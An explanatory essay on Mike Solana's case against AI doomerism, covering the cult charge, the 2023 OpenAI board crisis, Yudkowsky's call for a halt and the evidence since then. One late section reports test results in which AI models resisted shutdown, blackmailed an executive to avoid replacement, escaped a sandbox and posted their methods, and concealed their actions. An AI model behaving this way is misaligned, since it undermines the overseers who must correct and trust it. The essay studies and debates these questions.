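# Mike Solana's case against AI doomerism

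## Who Mike Solana is and which argument he attacks

Mike Solana is an American writer, the founder and editor-in-chief of the online publication Pirate Wires, and the chief marketing officer of Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture capital firm. He has written about artificial intelligence since 2022. In 2023 he published two long attacks on what critics call AI doomerism, the belief that advanced AI is likely to kill humanity or permanently disempower it. Some people who hold this belief accept the name "doomer", but many dislike it. Solana argues that they behave like a doomsday religion, have no evidence for the catastrophe they expect, invite violence and obstruct useful technology.

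Solana is only loosely an "anti-doomer". In his April 2023 essay *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*, he tells the doomer "you sound like a raving lunatic", but also writes that he sees "a great deal of risk" in AI and has angered AI's utopians by saying so for about a year. He has never set out his whole case in one place, so readers have to piece it together from essays, interviews and posts.

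### Pirate Wires and its editor

Solana studied English at Boston University. He edited non-fiction at Penguin before he joined Founders Fund, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Mike Solana* page, which also lists his novel, *Citizen Sim*. In August 2014 he wrote an essay for Wired urging authors to stop writing dystopian science fiction because, he argued, it makes people afraid of technology. The essay appeared eight years before OpenAI's ChatGPT brought AI to a mass public in late 2022.

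Solana works in marketing and events at the venture firm Founders Fund. The firm's staff page, *Michael Solana*, credits him with its podcast, its annual summit and Hereticon, a conference for ideas outside the mainstream. In *Mike Solana Wants You to Commit Thought-Crimes*, a piece for the libertarian magazine Reason, Suderman (2022) described Solana's work as branding that draws young investors and companies to the firm, and called him an "outspoken critic of moralizing, pessimistic tech journalism". Solana is not a machine-learning researcher, and his essays on AI deal mostly with the people around the technology.

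Pirate Wires began in 2020, during the pandemic, as a newsletter that followed a podcast by Solana. Founders Fund and Thiel put money into it, and it grew into a small media company with several editors and more than 100,000 subscribers. The Atlantic asked whether Silicon Valley money shapes its coverage; Solana says it is fully independent. On the site's page, he complains of political censorship and a flood of bad information, and sums up the outlet's stance as "As power centralizes, we sail for the outskirts". In a 2024 Business Insider article excerpted by Longreads, Zoë Bernard listed Anthony Fauci, diversity programmes at Google, the head of NPR and, above all, San Francisco's liberal politicians among its targets.

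Most of those targets are outside the technology industry, or at least outside its management, but AI doomers are not. In the April 2023 essay, Solana describes them as relatively pro-business, pro-technology people who know the subject well, and says the call is "coming from inside the house".

The Atlantic's profile of Solana, the opening of which RealClearBooks reprinted as *The Most Opinionated Man in America* (2024), starts with a list of his opinions: the moon should be a state, cats are bad, and the Capitol rioters should have been shot, the last of which he later retracted. His writing on AI also often mixes jokes and claims in the same sentence, so anyone judging his case fairly has to tell them apart.

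### What Founders Fund owns

Founders Fund has invested in several companies whose future is at stake in this dispute. The portfolio list on its website includes OpenAI, the data company Scale, the coding-agent company Cognition, and Palantir and Anduril, which sell AI-based systems to armed forces. It also includes a past investment, DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014.

Founders Fund reportedly bought OpenAI shares months before Solana wrote at length about the company in November 2023. In January, SiliconANGLE (2023) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the fund was in talks to buy shares from existing holders. In April, TechCrunch reported that venture firms had bought just over $300 million in shares at a valuation of $27 billion to $29 billion, and cited a source who said Founders Fund was among the buyers (reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation as *OpenAI closes $300M share sale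 at $27B-29B valuation*).

Founders Fund has since invested more heavily in AI. Kruppa, in *Founders Fund Shifts From Caution to Concentrated Bets on AI*, reported that it was putting more money into a few large holdings while rivals spread theirs widely. He named OpenAI, the data-centre builder Crusoe and General Matter, a nuclear-fuel startup that Founders Fund incubated. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026), OpenAI's main rival, named Founders Fund as a co-leader of a $30 billion funding round that valued Anthropic at $380 billion.

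A worldwide ban on training large AI systems would therefore cost Solana's employer a great deal of money. That is a reason to read him with care, but it does not make him wrong. A reader can examine whether anyone has evidence of a coming catastrophe without knowing who pays Solana. The financial interest matters more when he offers a judgement with little argument. In *OpenAI, the Complete Story*, for example, he asks whether powerful AI is better off under a giant corporation than under OpenAI's safety-minded board, and answers "yeah, probably". A shareholder in OpenAI had an obvious stake in that answer.

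In the same essay, Solana emphasizes other people's conflicts of interest. He points out that two board members had ties to Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and that Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. He does not mention Founders Fund's reported purchase of OpenAI shares, though he should have by the standard he applies to the board.

However, Founders Fund now also profits if Anthropic does well, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction.

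### The extinction argument in outline

The argument that Solana attacks is older than ChatGPT and does not depend on it. Its best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for some two decades. In its simplest form it has four steps:

1. People may build AI systems more capable than themselves. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for a system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.
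2. The goals of such a system are hard to specify and hard to check.
3. A capable system with the wrong goals would resist attempts to correct it.
4. If it resisted successfully, the result could be irreversible.

"Alignment" is researchers' term for the problem of making an AI system's goals and conduct fit what people intend. Part of the difficulty is saying what one wants. In *Chaos (A Future History of Artificial Intelligence)*, Solana uses the field's stock example of a machine that turns everyone into paperclips while trying to follow orders. An order to make as many paperclips as possible leaves out everything else the person giving it cares about, and a powerful enough system that followed it literally would sacrifice all of those things.

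The other part is finding out what a system has learned. Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals line by line. More than one underlying goal could produce good behaviour in training. The system might have the goals its makers intended, or it might only have learned to look good while they are watching.

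The claim about resisting correction doesn't depend on the system being malicious or conscious. A system will usually achieve less of its goal if someone switches it off or changes that goal. If it plans well enough to foresee this, it has a reason to prevent both and, by the same logic, to gather money, computing power and influence. Sceptics reply that this assumes a machine that pursues its own goals over long periods, and that engineers may never need to build one.

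The argument differs from ordinary worries about product safety because it concerns irreversible harm. Engineers normally learn from accidents, but they may not get a second attempt if a system can outmanoeuvre the people overseeing it. Philosophers call this kind of danger an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future.

Someone can find every step plausible and still think the conclusion unlikely, because all four have to hold. The overall probability is the product of the steps' probabilities, each judged on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. At 90 per cent for each step, the product is about 66 per cent. At 50 per cent, it is about 6 per cent. People who accept the same outline can therefore reach very different estimates. Adelstein, whom Fortune (2025) quoted defending effective altruism, said that even AI developers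 think there is "a few-percent chance" of extinction. Someone with that estimate is not a doomer in the strict sense, though a few per cent chance of everyone dying is still alarming.

Solana accepts part of the argument. In the April 2023 essay, he agrees with Yudkowsky that a sufficiently advanced AGI would be too intelligent to predict. In "Chaos", a few months earlier, he had judged the AI of the day "nowhere near advanced enough" to end the world by accident, and concluded that for now "the only alignment that matters is an alignment of values" between the people who control the machines and everyone else. Yudkowsky uses "alignment" for a different problem, and an AI perfectly aligned in his sense would leave Solana's problem unsolved if a bad owner controlled it.

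### Who makes the argument, and what they want done

Solana usually criticizes two overlapping groups, rationalists and effective altruists. The rationalists are the community around Yudkowsky's writings and the forum LessWrong, where members developed much of the extinction argument. Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning, and it is a large funder of AI safety work. In the November 2023 essay, Solana calls it a philosophy of charity popular among rationalists and says concern about extinction gradually overtook its other causes. Many effective altruists work on poverty or animal welfare and have little to do with AI.

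Many people outside both groups take the risk seriously. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes a 2023 statement by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed it, as did Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and all three went on building AI. The statement named no policy, so its signers could agree on it while disagreeing about nearly everything that should be done about the risk.

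People who want regulation would let development continue under rules, such as safety tests before release or a duty to report accidents. The open letter of March 2023, which Elon Musk signed, went further and called for a six-month pause on training systems stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Yudkowsky didn't sign the letter because he thought it was too weak. In TIME magazine, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt, backed by force if necessary.

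Campaign groups have since taken up the demand for a halt. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) describes PauseAI as a group that advocates halting AI development, and quotes its condemnation of the attack. Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) shows Holly Elmore, the founder of PauseAI's American branch, at a demonstration on Capitol Hill. So someone who wants all AI development to stop can pursue that aim through lawful protest.

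Solana is not consistent in separating these positions. In April 2023 he distinguishes the open letter from Yudkowsky's call for a halt, though he calls the letter's supporters "vanilla doomers". By November he has mostly dropped the distinction. In the OpenAI essay he uses "decel" for both Yudkowsky and the board members who dismissed Altman. The word is short for "decelerationist" and is an insult for anyone who wants AI development slowed. His evidence against two of the board members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, includes their seats on the advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. A seat there suggests an interest in how governments and companies should manage AI, but it is not evidence that either woman wanted a worldwide halt.

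Solana asks for "a lot more transparency" from the people building AI. Many advocates of regulation ask for the same thing, although he does not say that the law should require it.

### The texts and their dates

For the undated essays, the dates below rest on the news that Solana mentions in them.

- "Demonic", Pirate Wires no. 78, September 2022: on AI-generated art. Pirate Wires (2026) lists it under 21 September.
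- "Chaos", no. 87, around January 2023: on a future that is neither utopia nor apocalypse.
- "Sex and Robots", Tuesday report no. 2, early 2023: a news digest that touches on the chatbot race.
- "Bomb the Data Centers", Tuesday report no. 10, early April 2023: on Yudkowsky's TIME article.
- "OpenAI, the Complete Story", no. 108, Thanksgiving week, November 2023: on the dismissal and return of Altman.
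- Lonsdale (2024), in *Mike Solana on Exposing Government Corruption*, 8 February 2024: a podcast on the media, censorship and San Francisco.
- Newcomer's *Silicon Valley's Media War* (2025), 17 October 2025: a podcast on technology and the press.
- "Slop World", 2025: on bots and AI-generated content, which Pirate Wires (2025) lists under Solana's name.
- "Goonpocalypse", no. 143, 22 July 2025: on an AI companion from Musk's company xAI. Pirate Wires (2025) lists it in the numbered series in which Solana's essays appear.
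- A remark of April 2026, which The AI Daily Brief reports: that publishing photographs of Altman's home during coverage of the attacks on it contributes to violence.

Solana published his two direct attacks on doomers in 2023, the first about four months after ChatGPT's release. None of the essays that Pirate Wires credits to him in its review of 2025 is about human extinction by AI.

Articles by Solana's colleagues are separate from his own case, even where they fit his outlook. The same review credits Blake Dodge with an article disputing that ChatGPT drives healthy people into psychosis, and Dodge and Harris Sockel with one disputing that data centres are causing a water crisis. Dodge also reported from a technology and policy forum, where she gently criticised the idea of selling off national forests to power data centres and beat China at AI.

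## The charge that AI doomerism is a cult

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Over the next three days the board appointed two successive interim chiefs, Microsoft hired Altman, and more than 95 per cent of the staff threatened to quit, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. Altman was back within the week. As the crisis ended, Solana published "OpenAI, the Complete Story", in which he explained the crisis by claiming that a cult had taken over the board.

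### The argument, step by step

Solana scatters his premises among jokes about the people involved. In order, they are:

1. Effective altruists have always talked about existential risk in "almost sacred-sounding language".
2. For them, extinction by AGI came to outrank every other risk, and fear of it became "a kind of obsessive faith for atheists".
3. The believers are a small, insular group with its own culture. All such groups are prone to the same irrational psychology, including those that call themselves rationalist.
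4. OpenAI's directors owned no shares in the company, so status was the only reward left to them.
5. They sought that status from other effective altruists, and few people in that circle have more of it than Eliezer Yudkowsky.
6. The board therefore acted as part of "a kind of doomsday cult that worships an all-powerful, evil AI god".

Solana had already suggested in April 2023 why clever people in particular would join. He wrote that predicting doom had become "a tech industry intelligence signal". On this account, people who publicly fear AI hint that they have a special insight into intelligence itself, and sceptics risk looking slow.

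The first two premises rest on a resemblance to religion. Solana quotes no effective altruist using sacred language, but the resemblance is easy to see: a being of superhuman power is coming, the world may end, and a few people saw it first. This resemblance doesn't make the warning false. Astronomers who were first to warn that a large asteroid could end the world would resemble prophets too, but whether they were right would depend on the asteroid's orbit.

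The fourth premise conflicts with the rest of the essay. Solana says the directors had no economic motive, but he also accuses three of them of conflicts of interest, including Adam D'Angelo, whose company had a product that competed with OpenAI's. A fourth director, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, later testified that he had owned OpenAI equity. Solana is right that a non-profit's outside directors normally have no shares to protect, but they can have motives other than status. OpenAI's founders had set up the board to put the safe development of AI ahead of profit, and the directors may have been trying to do that.

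### Whether the word fits

Solana never says what makes a group a cult. In his 1981 essay "Cult Formation", the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton listed three characteristics of cults: a leader whom members come to worship, coercive persuasion, and exploitation of members. Most people would add isolation from outsiders, and many would add believers who keep defending failed prophecies.

Yudkowsky comes closest to being the leader, and Solana calls him the "atheist Pope of Rationalism". But he can't settle doctrine. In 2022 Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, posted a long list of disagreements with him on LessWrong, and readers voted it one of the site's most popular posts. Solana's evidence that Yudkowsky had influence over OpenAI's board consists of Yudkowsky's posts during the crisis and a denial that Solana found suspicious. Neither shows that Yudkowsky had any contact with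 the directors.

The charge of isolation is stronger. Many rationalists in the San Francisco Bay Area share houses, date one another and work for organisations that depend on the same few funders. Someone who stops believing may lose friends and a job. But rationalists publish their arguments on open websites, where critics answer them.

Control is harder to find in the wider community. Effective altruists encourage people to give away a tenth of their income or change careers, but they can stop whenever they like. No central body takes members' savings, chooses their partners or punishes them for leaving.

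On prophecy, Solana recalls Yudkowsky telling him in person that everyone would be dying "by 2027 or so". If he remembers correctly, the prediction will soon be tested. Yudkowsky also made a public bet in 2017, taking $100 from the economist Bryan Caplan and agreeing to repay double, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. He presented the bet partly as a joke about Caplan's habit of winning. Neither date has passed, so nobody can yet say how Yudkowsky's followers would respond to a failed prediction.

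### Cultic groups on the rationalist fringe

Some smaller groups that grew out of the rationalist community fit the word "cult" much better. The most notorious is the Zizians, a handful of people around a blogger who writes as Ziz. Journalists have linked the group to six deaths, including that of a US Border Patrol agent shot in Vermont in January 2025. Several members had attended rationalist events, but by 2019 they were protesting against the community's main institutions. Rationalists were warning one another about the group years before the shooting.

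Much of what outsiders know about these groups comes from former members. In 2021 Zoe Curzi wrote about her time at Leverage Research, a Bay Area organisation that studied psychology and hoped to use its findings to change the world. She described secrecy and long sessions in which staff probed one another's minds, and said that leaving had been traumatic. Jessica Taylor then wrote about her time as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded to work on AI risk. She described secrecy about research and constant fear of imminent catastrophe, and connected them to her psychotic episode. Other rationalists disputed her explanation at length in the comments, and some put more of the blame on a separate social circle.

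In a 2025 essay for the magazine Asterisk, Ozy Brennan, a member of the community, asked why it had produced so many cults and counted perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs. Brennan's explanations include isolation, endless mutual psychoanalysis, and the conviction that the group's work will decide the fate of the world. Half a dozen looks like a lot for a community with thousands of active members, though nobody has a reliable base rate for comparison.

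These cases are better evidence for Solana's third premise than anything in his own essay. People who believe that everything is at stake may put up with treatment they would otherwise refuse. But Leverage was mainly concerned with psychology, and the Zizians with animals and their own theories of the mind. Fear of AI is central only in Taylor's account, and none of the three cases involves OpenAI's directors.

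### How small the circle of believers is

By the time Solana called the believers "small" and "insular", the heads of three leading AI companies had signed the 2023 statement, which ranked extinction by AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, had also signed it, and both had come to AI risk late and from outside rationalism. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely, and put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

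Surveys reach further than lists of signatures. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked different respondents slightly different questions about extinction:

| What the question asked about | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | 5% |
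| The same outcome, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 10% |
| The same outcome as in the first question, within the next 100 years | 5% |

The second question describes a narrower event than the first, since loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction. A consistent group would give it a lower probability, but these researchers gave it a higher one, so the figures are rough. Only about 15 per cent of the people contacted took part, and those who worry about the subject may have been more likely to reply. The survey's organisers also belong to the circle Solana is describing.

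A median of 5 per cent shows that many AI researchers take the danger seriously without sharing Yudkowsky's near-certainty, though it does not make most of them doomers. Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts suggests that they did not get the idea from Yudkowsky's writings. In it, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", a term that people who had absorbed the rationalists' doctrine would know. It is the standard name for the claim that almost any goal gives a machine reason to gather power and avoid being switched off.

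In September 2026 the belief reached a much larger audience. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out. By the time he spoke to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, the post had more than 115 million views. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million, by Lichtenberg's count. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Two months earlier, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development.

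View counts do not measure agreement, however. Lichtenberg points to what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whatever the evidence. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones. Public anger about data centres had also given Coxon a receptive audience that earlier dissenters lacked.

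Coxon's case doesn't fit easily with the theory that people predict doom for status. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, though he kept his equity in OpenAI. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety and that he was worried about what competition would lead to. He also called the word doom "kind of silly". Giving up the shares is good evidence that he was sincere, but it does little to refute Solana, because members of real cults also make sacrifices and because few acts in 2026 brought anyone more attention.

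### What came out about the firing

Solana wrote within days of Altman's dismissal, when the directors had given almost no explanation for it. He relied on a statement by OpenAI's chief operating officer that the cause was a breakdown in communication, not malfeasance, and joked that the board had changed history because "Sam was a bad texter".

The vote count already weakened Solana's argument. The board had six members, so a majority needed four votes. Only two members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. They could not have removed Altman without Sutskever and D'Angelo, and Solana himself calls D'Angelo "arguably sane".

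In May 2024, Toner said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years, in some cases "outright lying", and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter (Fortune, 2024). *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an account based on a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, reports that Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three controversial changes to GPT-4, and that Toner later found it had approved only one.

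Fuller testimony came in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had gathered evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Solana had wondered whether the others deceived Sutskever with the language of effective altruism. In an earlier deposition, Sutskever said he had not had much contact with Toner or McCauley in 2023. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. She did not believe him, according to Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026).

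Altman rejected such descriptions and told the court that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). The jury rejected Musk's suit, but the suit concerned OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins, so the verdict did not decide whether Altman had misled his directors.

OpenAI's position is also hard to reconcile with Solana's. After a review by the law firm WilmerHale, OpenAI announced in March 2024 that the old board had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The new directors repeated this when former board members argued otherwise, according to Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024). OpenAI published only a summary of the review, and the company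 had an interest in the result. But if the summary is right, the old board did not dismiss Altman because it feared the end of the world.

Two episodes count in Solana's favour. He had cited a New York Times report that Toner told executives the company's destruction could fulfil the board's mission, and Sutskever confirmed under oath that she had said something of the kind. OpenAI's mission was to make AGI benefit humanity, which does not strictly require OpenAI to survive, but few directors would say so to frightened executives. Sutskever also recalled that Anthropic and the board briefly discussed a merger that weekend, and the other directors were far more open to it than he was. Toner and McCauley's beliefs may well have affected how much damage to the company they would accept.

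Inexperience explains much of the rest. Sutskever took most of his evidence from Murati and did not check it with the other people involved. He later called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

Even if Solana is right about everyone's motives, and each person who predicts doom does so to impress friends, AI could still be dangerous. Whether a capable machine would resist correction depends on facts about machines. Rejecting a claim because of how people came to believe it is the genetic fallacy.

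The charge can still affect how much weight other people's belief deserves. Suppose someone starts with a 5 per cent estimate of catastrophe, and an expert is twice as likely to sound the alarm if the danger is real as if it is not. One warning should raise the estimate to about 10 per cent, and ten independent warnings to about 98 per cent. If nine of the ten experts are merely repeating the first, the estimate should stay at about 10 per cent. If all ten would have sounded the alarm anyway, to look clever, it should return to 5 per cent but not fall to zero, because their warnings would then be evidence of neither danger nor safety.

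How much the believers' agreement counts therefore depends on how independent they are. Hubinger worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic, and safety teams at AI companies recruit heavily from the circles Solana describes, so their agreement counts for less than it would if they had reached their views independently. Hinton's agreement counts for more because he is more independent of those circles.

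### Replies to the charge, and Solana's question to his own side

Rationalists began answering this accusation long before Solana made it, and the replies discussed here address the argument without mentioning him.

Yudkowsky accepts part of the charge. In "Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult", a 2007 essay, he argued that any group will become cultish unless it makes an effort to resist, because people naturally favour insiders and exaggerate the virtues of a cause they love. That is close to Solana's third premise. In "Cultish Countercultishness", from the same year, he added that there is no sharp line between cults and other groups, and that people too afraid of joining a cult to agree with anyone are also reasoning badly. The fringe groups show that knowing about the danger of becoming cultish doesn't protect a community from it.

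In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan responds to critics from the left. The philosopher Émile Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru group rationalism, effective altruism and five related outlooks under one acronym, and Torres calls the result a secular religion. Brennan replies that atheists have long looked for meaning in improving this world, and that this isn't sinister. Someone can also fear advanced AI without accepting the other beliefs in the bundle. Brennan sees the real disagreement as factual, since how much people worry about AI depends on whether they think it might cause extinction within 30 years. This reply works equally well against Solana's use of "cult". It is weaker on the question of trust, since the people someone lives and works with can affect which facts that person finds convincing.

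Solana also criticizes his own side. He shared the industry's anger at the board, but the unanimity bothered him. People had compared Altman to Steve Jobs and then to Jesus Christ, and almost nobody was asking what it would mean for Microsoft to control the technology. "Our own cult, perhaps?" he wrote. By then, at least 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had vowed to leave unless Altman returned. Many owned shares they were about to sell in a deal valuing the company at about $86 billion, and his absence put the deal in doubt.

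## The charge that the predicted apocalypse has no evidence and invites violence

On 29 March 2023, TIME published Yudkowsky's article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. Solana answered it about a week later, seven months before the OpenAI crisis, in "Bomb the Data Centers".

Yudkowsky was responding to that month's open letter, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. The letter called for the six-month pause and for governments to step in if AI companies refused to stop. It had 1,125 signatures when Business Insider reported on it, including Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's. Some signatures were fake. Solana notes with pleasure that Altman, Bill Gates and the rapper Ja Rule all appeared on the list at some point.

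### What Yudkowsky proposed

Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for armies. Governments would shut down large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

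Solana quotes the passages on airstrikes and nuclear war word for word, and readers who find them shocking haven't misread them, but his summary is less exact. He says Yudkowsky would bomb "any country that attempts to build new GPU clusters", whereas Yudkowsky wrote of striking a data centre that violated an international agreement. He also claims that Yudkowsky prefers a higher risk of nuclear war to "the release of OpenAI's latest chatbot". GPT-4 had already been out for two weeks when Yudkowsky wrote, and he was worried about the far more capable systems that might follow it.

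In April 2026 Yudkowsky accused some opponents of inventing a quotation in which he called for "bombing datacenters". As an example of what he did mean, he said that if North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, the United States and China should warn it to shut the centre down, and use conventional missiles only if diplomacy failed. Solana's title describes this last resort accurately enough, but leaves out the treaty, the warning and North Korea's refusal. Yudkowsky is partly to blame for the confusion. Before the TIME article, he had made an off-the-cuff remark imagining a treaty under which the two powers would use nuclear weapons. He later withdrew the remark and apologised for it.

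Yudkowsky calls the airstrike lawful force, like the force behind a tax bill, because people know the rules and can avoid the punishment. The argument holds for a country that has signed the treaty, but one that hasn't signed has broken no promise, and the UN Charter lets states use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. He could call the strike self-defence, but only if the data centre really is a mortal danger.

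Most of the disagreement is about how likely AI is to kill everyone. Suppose a strike on a data centre has a 10 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war that would kill half of humanity, for an expected loss of 5 per cent of everyone alive. The strike is the safer choice if leaving the data centre alone has a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone, but reckless if the chance is 1 per cent. The chance of extinction needed to justify the strike is lower if future generations count, because extinction would prevent them from existing, and higher if the strike might not work.

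Some effective altruists shared Solana's unease. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* wrote that a prominent member's call for pre-emptive strikes should make people take seriously the case against "naive utilitarianism", the habit of doing crazy-sounding things because of a calculation.

### Magic and unpredictability

Yudkowsky wrote little in TIME about how an AI would kill anyone. He suggested that it could email DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins on demand, and so build artificial life or go "straight to postbiological molecular manufacturing". "So, magic, basically," Solana replies. Companies already make DNA to order from sequences that customers send them, but machinery that an AI would assemble molecule by molecule doesn't exist, and Yudkowsky gave TIME's readers no reason to think that an AI could invent it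 quickly.

Yet in his next paragraph Solana agrees that a sufficiently advanced AGI would be too intelligent to predict. If he means this, he can't also demand to see its plan in advance. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster doesn't know which moves will beat him, but he can be fairly sure he will lose.

Unpredictability is a problem for Yudkowsky as well. The beginner knows that the grandmaster wants to win, but nobody knows what an AGI would want. If people knew nothing about its goals, they could not confidently predict either extinction or safety. Yudkowsky answers this with instrumental convergence, the claim that a machine would seek power whatever its goals. Solana can consistently call AGI unpredictable and dismiss the predicted catastrophe only if he rejects that claim, which he never discusses.

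### Teller and the burning atmosphere

Solana cites the physicist Edward Teller, who suggested in 1942 that an atomic explosion might ignite the earth's atmosphere. According to Solana, another physicist, Arthur Compton, argued for stopping work even if the risk was minuscule, but the work continued and "Now we have nuclear power". Solana admits this is a single anecdote, but says the doomers have none.

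Solana leaves out the calculation of whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Teller raised the idea at a meeting Robert Oppenheimer had convened in Berkeley. He feared that the bomb's heat would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that each fusion would release enough energy to set off more. Hans Bethe soon did the calculations and found this extremely unlikely. Compton later recalled that, before anyone built a bomb, he had wanted a firm conclusion that it could not explode the air or the sea. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him in 1959, reported that the highest risk he would accept was about three in a million. The 1946 Los Alamos report on the question, which Teller helped write, found that the air would lose energy faster than the reaction could supply it, but still recommended further work.

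The story helps Solana in one respect, because a brilliant man feared the end of the world and was wrong. But the physicists had good reason to go ahead, because they understood the relevant forces well enough to calculate the risk. Nobody can do the same for a superhuman AI, since no equations predict what goals a trained network will have. Safety researchers who want strong evidence of safety before anyone builds such a system are asking for roughly what Compton asked for.

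In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute almost nothing. The philosopher Toby Ord compares the two calculations in his 2020 book *The Precipice* to warn against trusting such work too much.

No extinction risk could meet Solana's demand for an anecdote, because if a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to report it.

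### What tests have found since 2023

Solana wrote that "real evidence" of "actual, impending, literal apocalypse" could change his position, and joked that he might then say "okay, maybe bomb the nerds". In early 2023, AI seemed to him "a very powerful mirror, trained on human language" that could do most legal work. Three years later, Anthropic's Mythos model was finding new vulnerabilities in decades-old open-source software, as Platformer noted.

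Researchers have also tested whether AI systems resist correction. For *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave 16 models from several companies access to a fictional firm's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and they knew of no such case in real use. In a variant, Claude blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent of those where it stated that it was in a test. A model may therefore behave worse in real use than it does in tests.

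Palisade Research, a nonprofit, ran a simpler experiment in 2025. It gave OpenAI's o3 a set of maths problems and warned the model that its computer would shut down before it had finished. o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade told it to allow the shutdown, o3 still interfered in 7 of 100. Researchers at Google DeepMind then made it clear that the shutdown took priority over the maths, and the resistance disappeared. Confusion about which instruction mattered more explains this better than a wish to survive.

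Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Mythos describes a more striking case, in which an early version of the model followed a test instruction to break out of a sealed computing environment and send a message to the researcher in charge. Without being asked, it then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites. Anthropic also found rare cases in which early versions hid what they had done. Even so, the company judged Mythos its best-aligned model to date.

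None of this comes close to the evidence Solana asked for. The researchers had cornered the models or told them to escape, and nobody permanently lost control of a system. The results do support two steps of the extinction argument: developers can't reliably make models behave as they want, and a system with a task will sometimes work against the people who interrupt it. It is still unknown whether such a system could defeat a determined effort to stop it. Solana's standard of evidence is also too high to be much use in setting policy, because evidence of an impending apocalypse might arrive too late to prevent it.

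### A more careful version of the objection

In November 2025 Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil made a better case for scepticism in their essay "Unfalsifiable stories of doom". They have a stake in the outcome too, because they founded Mechanize, a startup that builds training environments for AI agents and hopes eventually to automate all work. They argued that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares had published two months earlier, relies on parables and analogies where it needs evidence.

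Their central complaint is that nothing seems to count against the theory. Believers treat an AI's misbehavior in a test as confirmation, but if the AI behaves well, they can reply that it is still too weak to rebel or is only pretending. Because the theory fits both results, neither is evidence for it.

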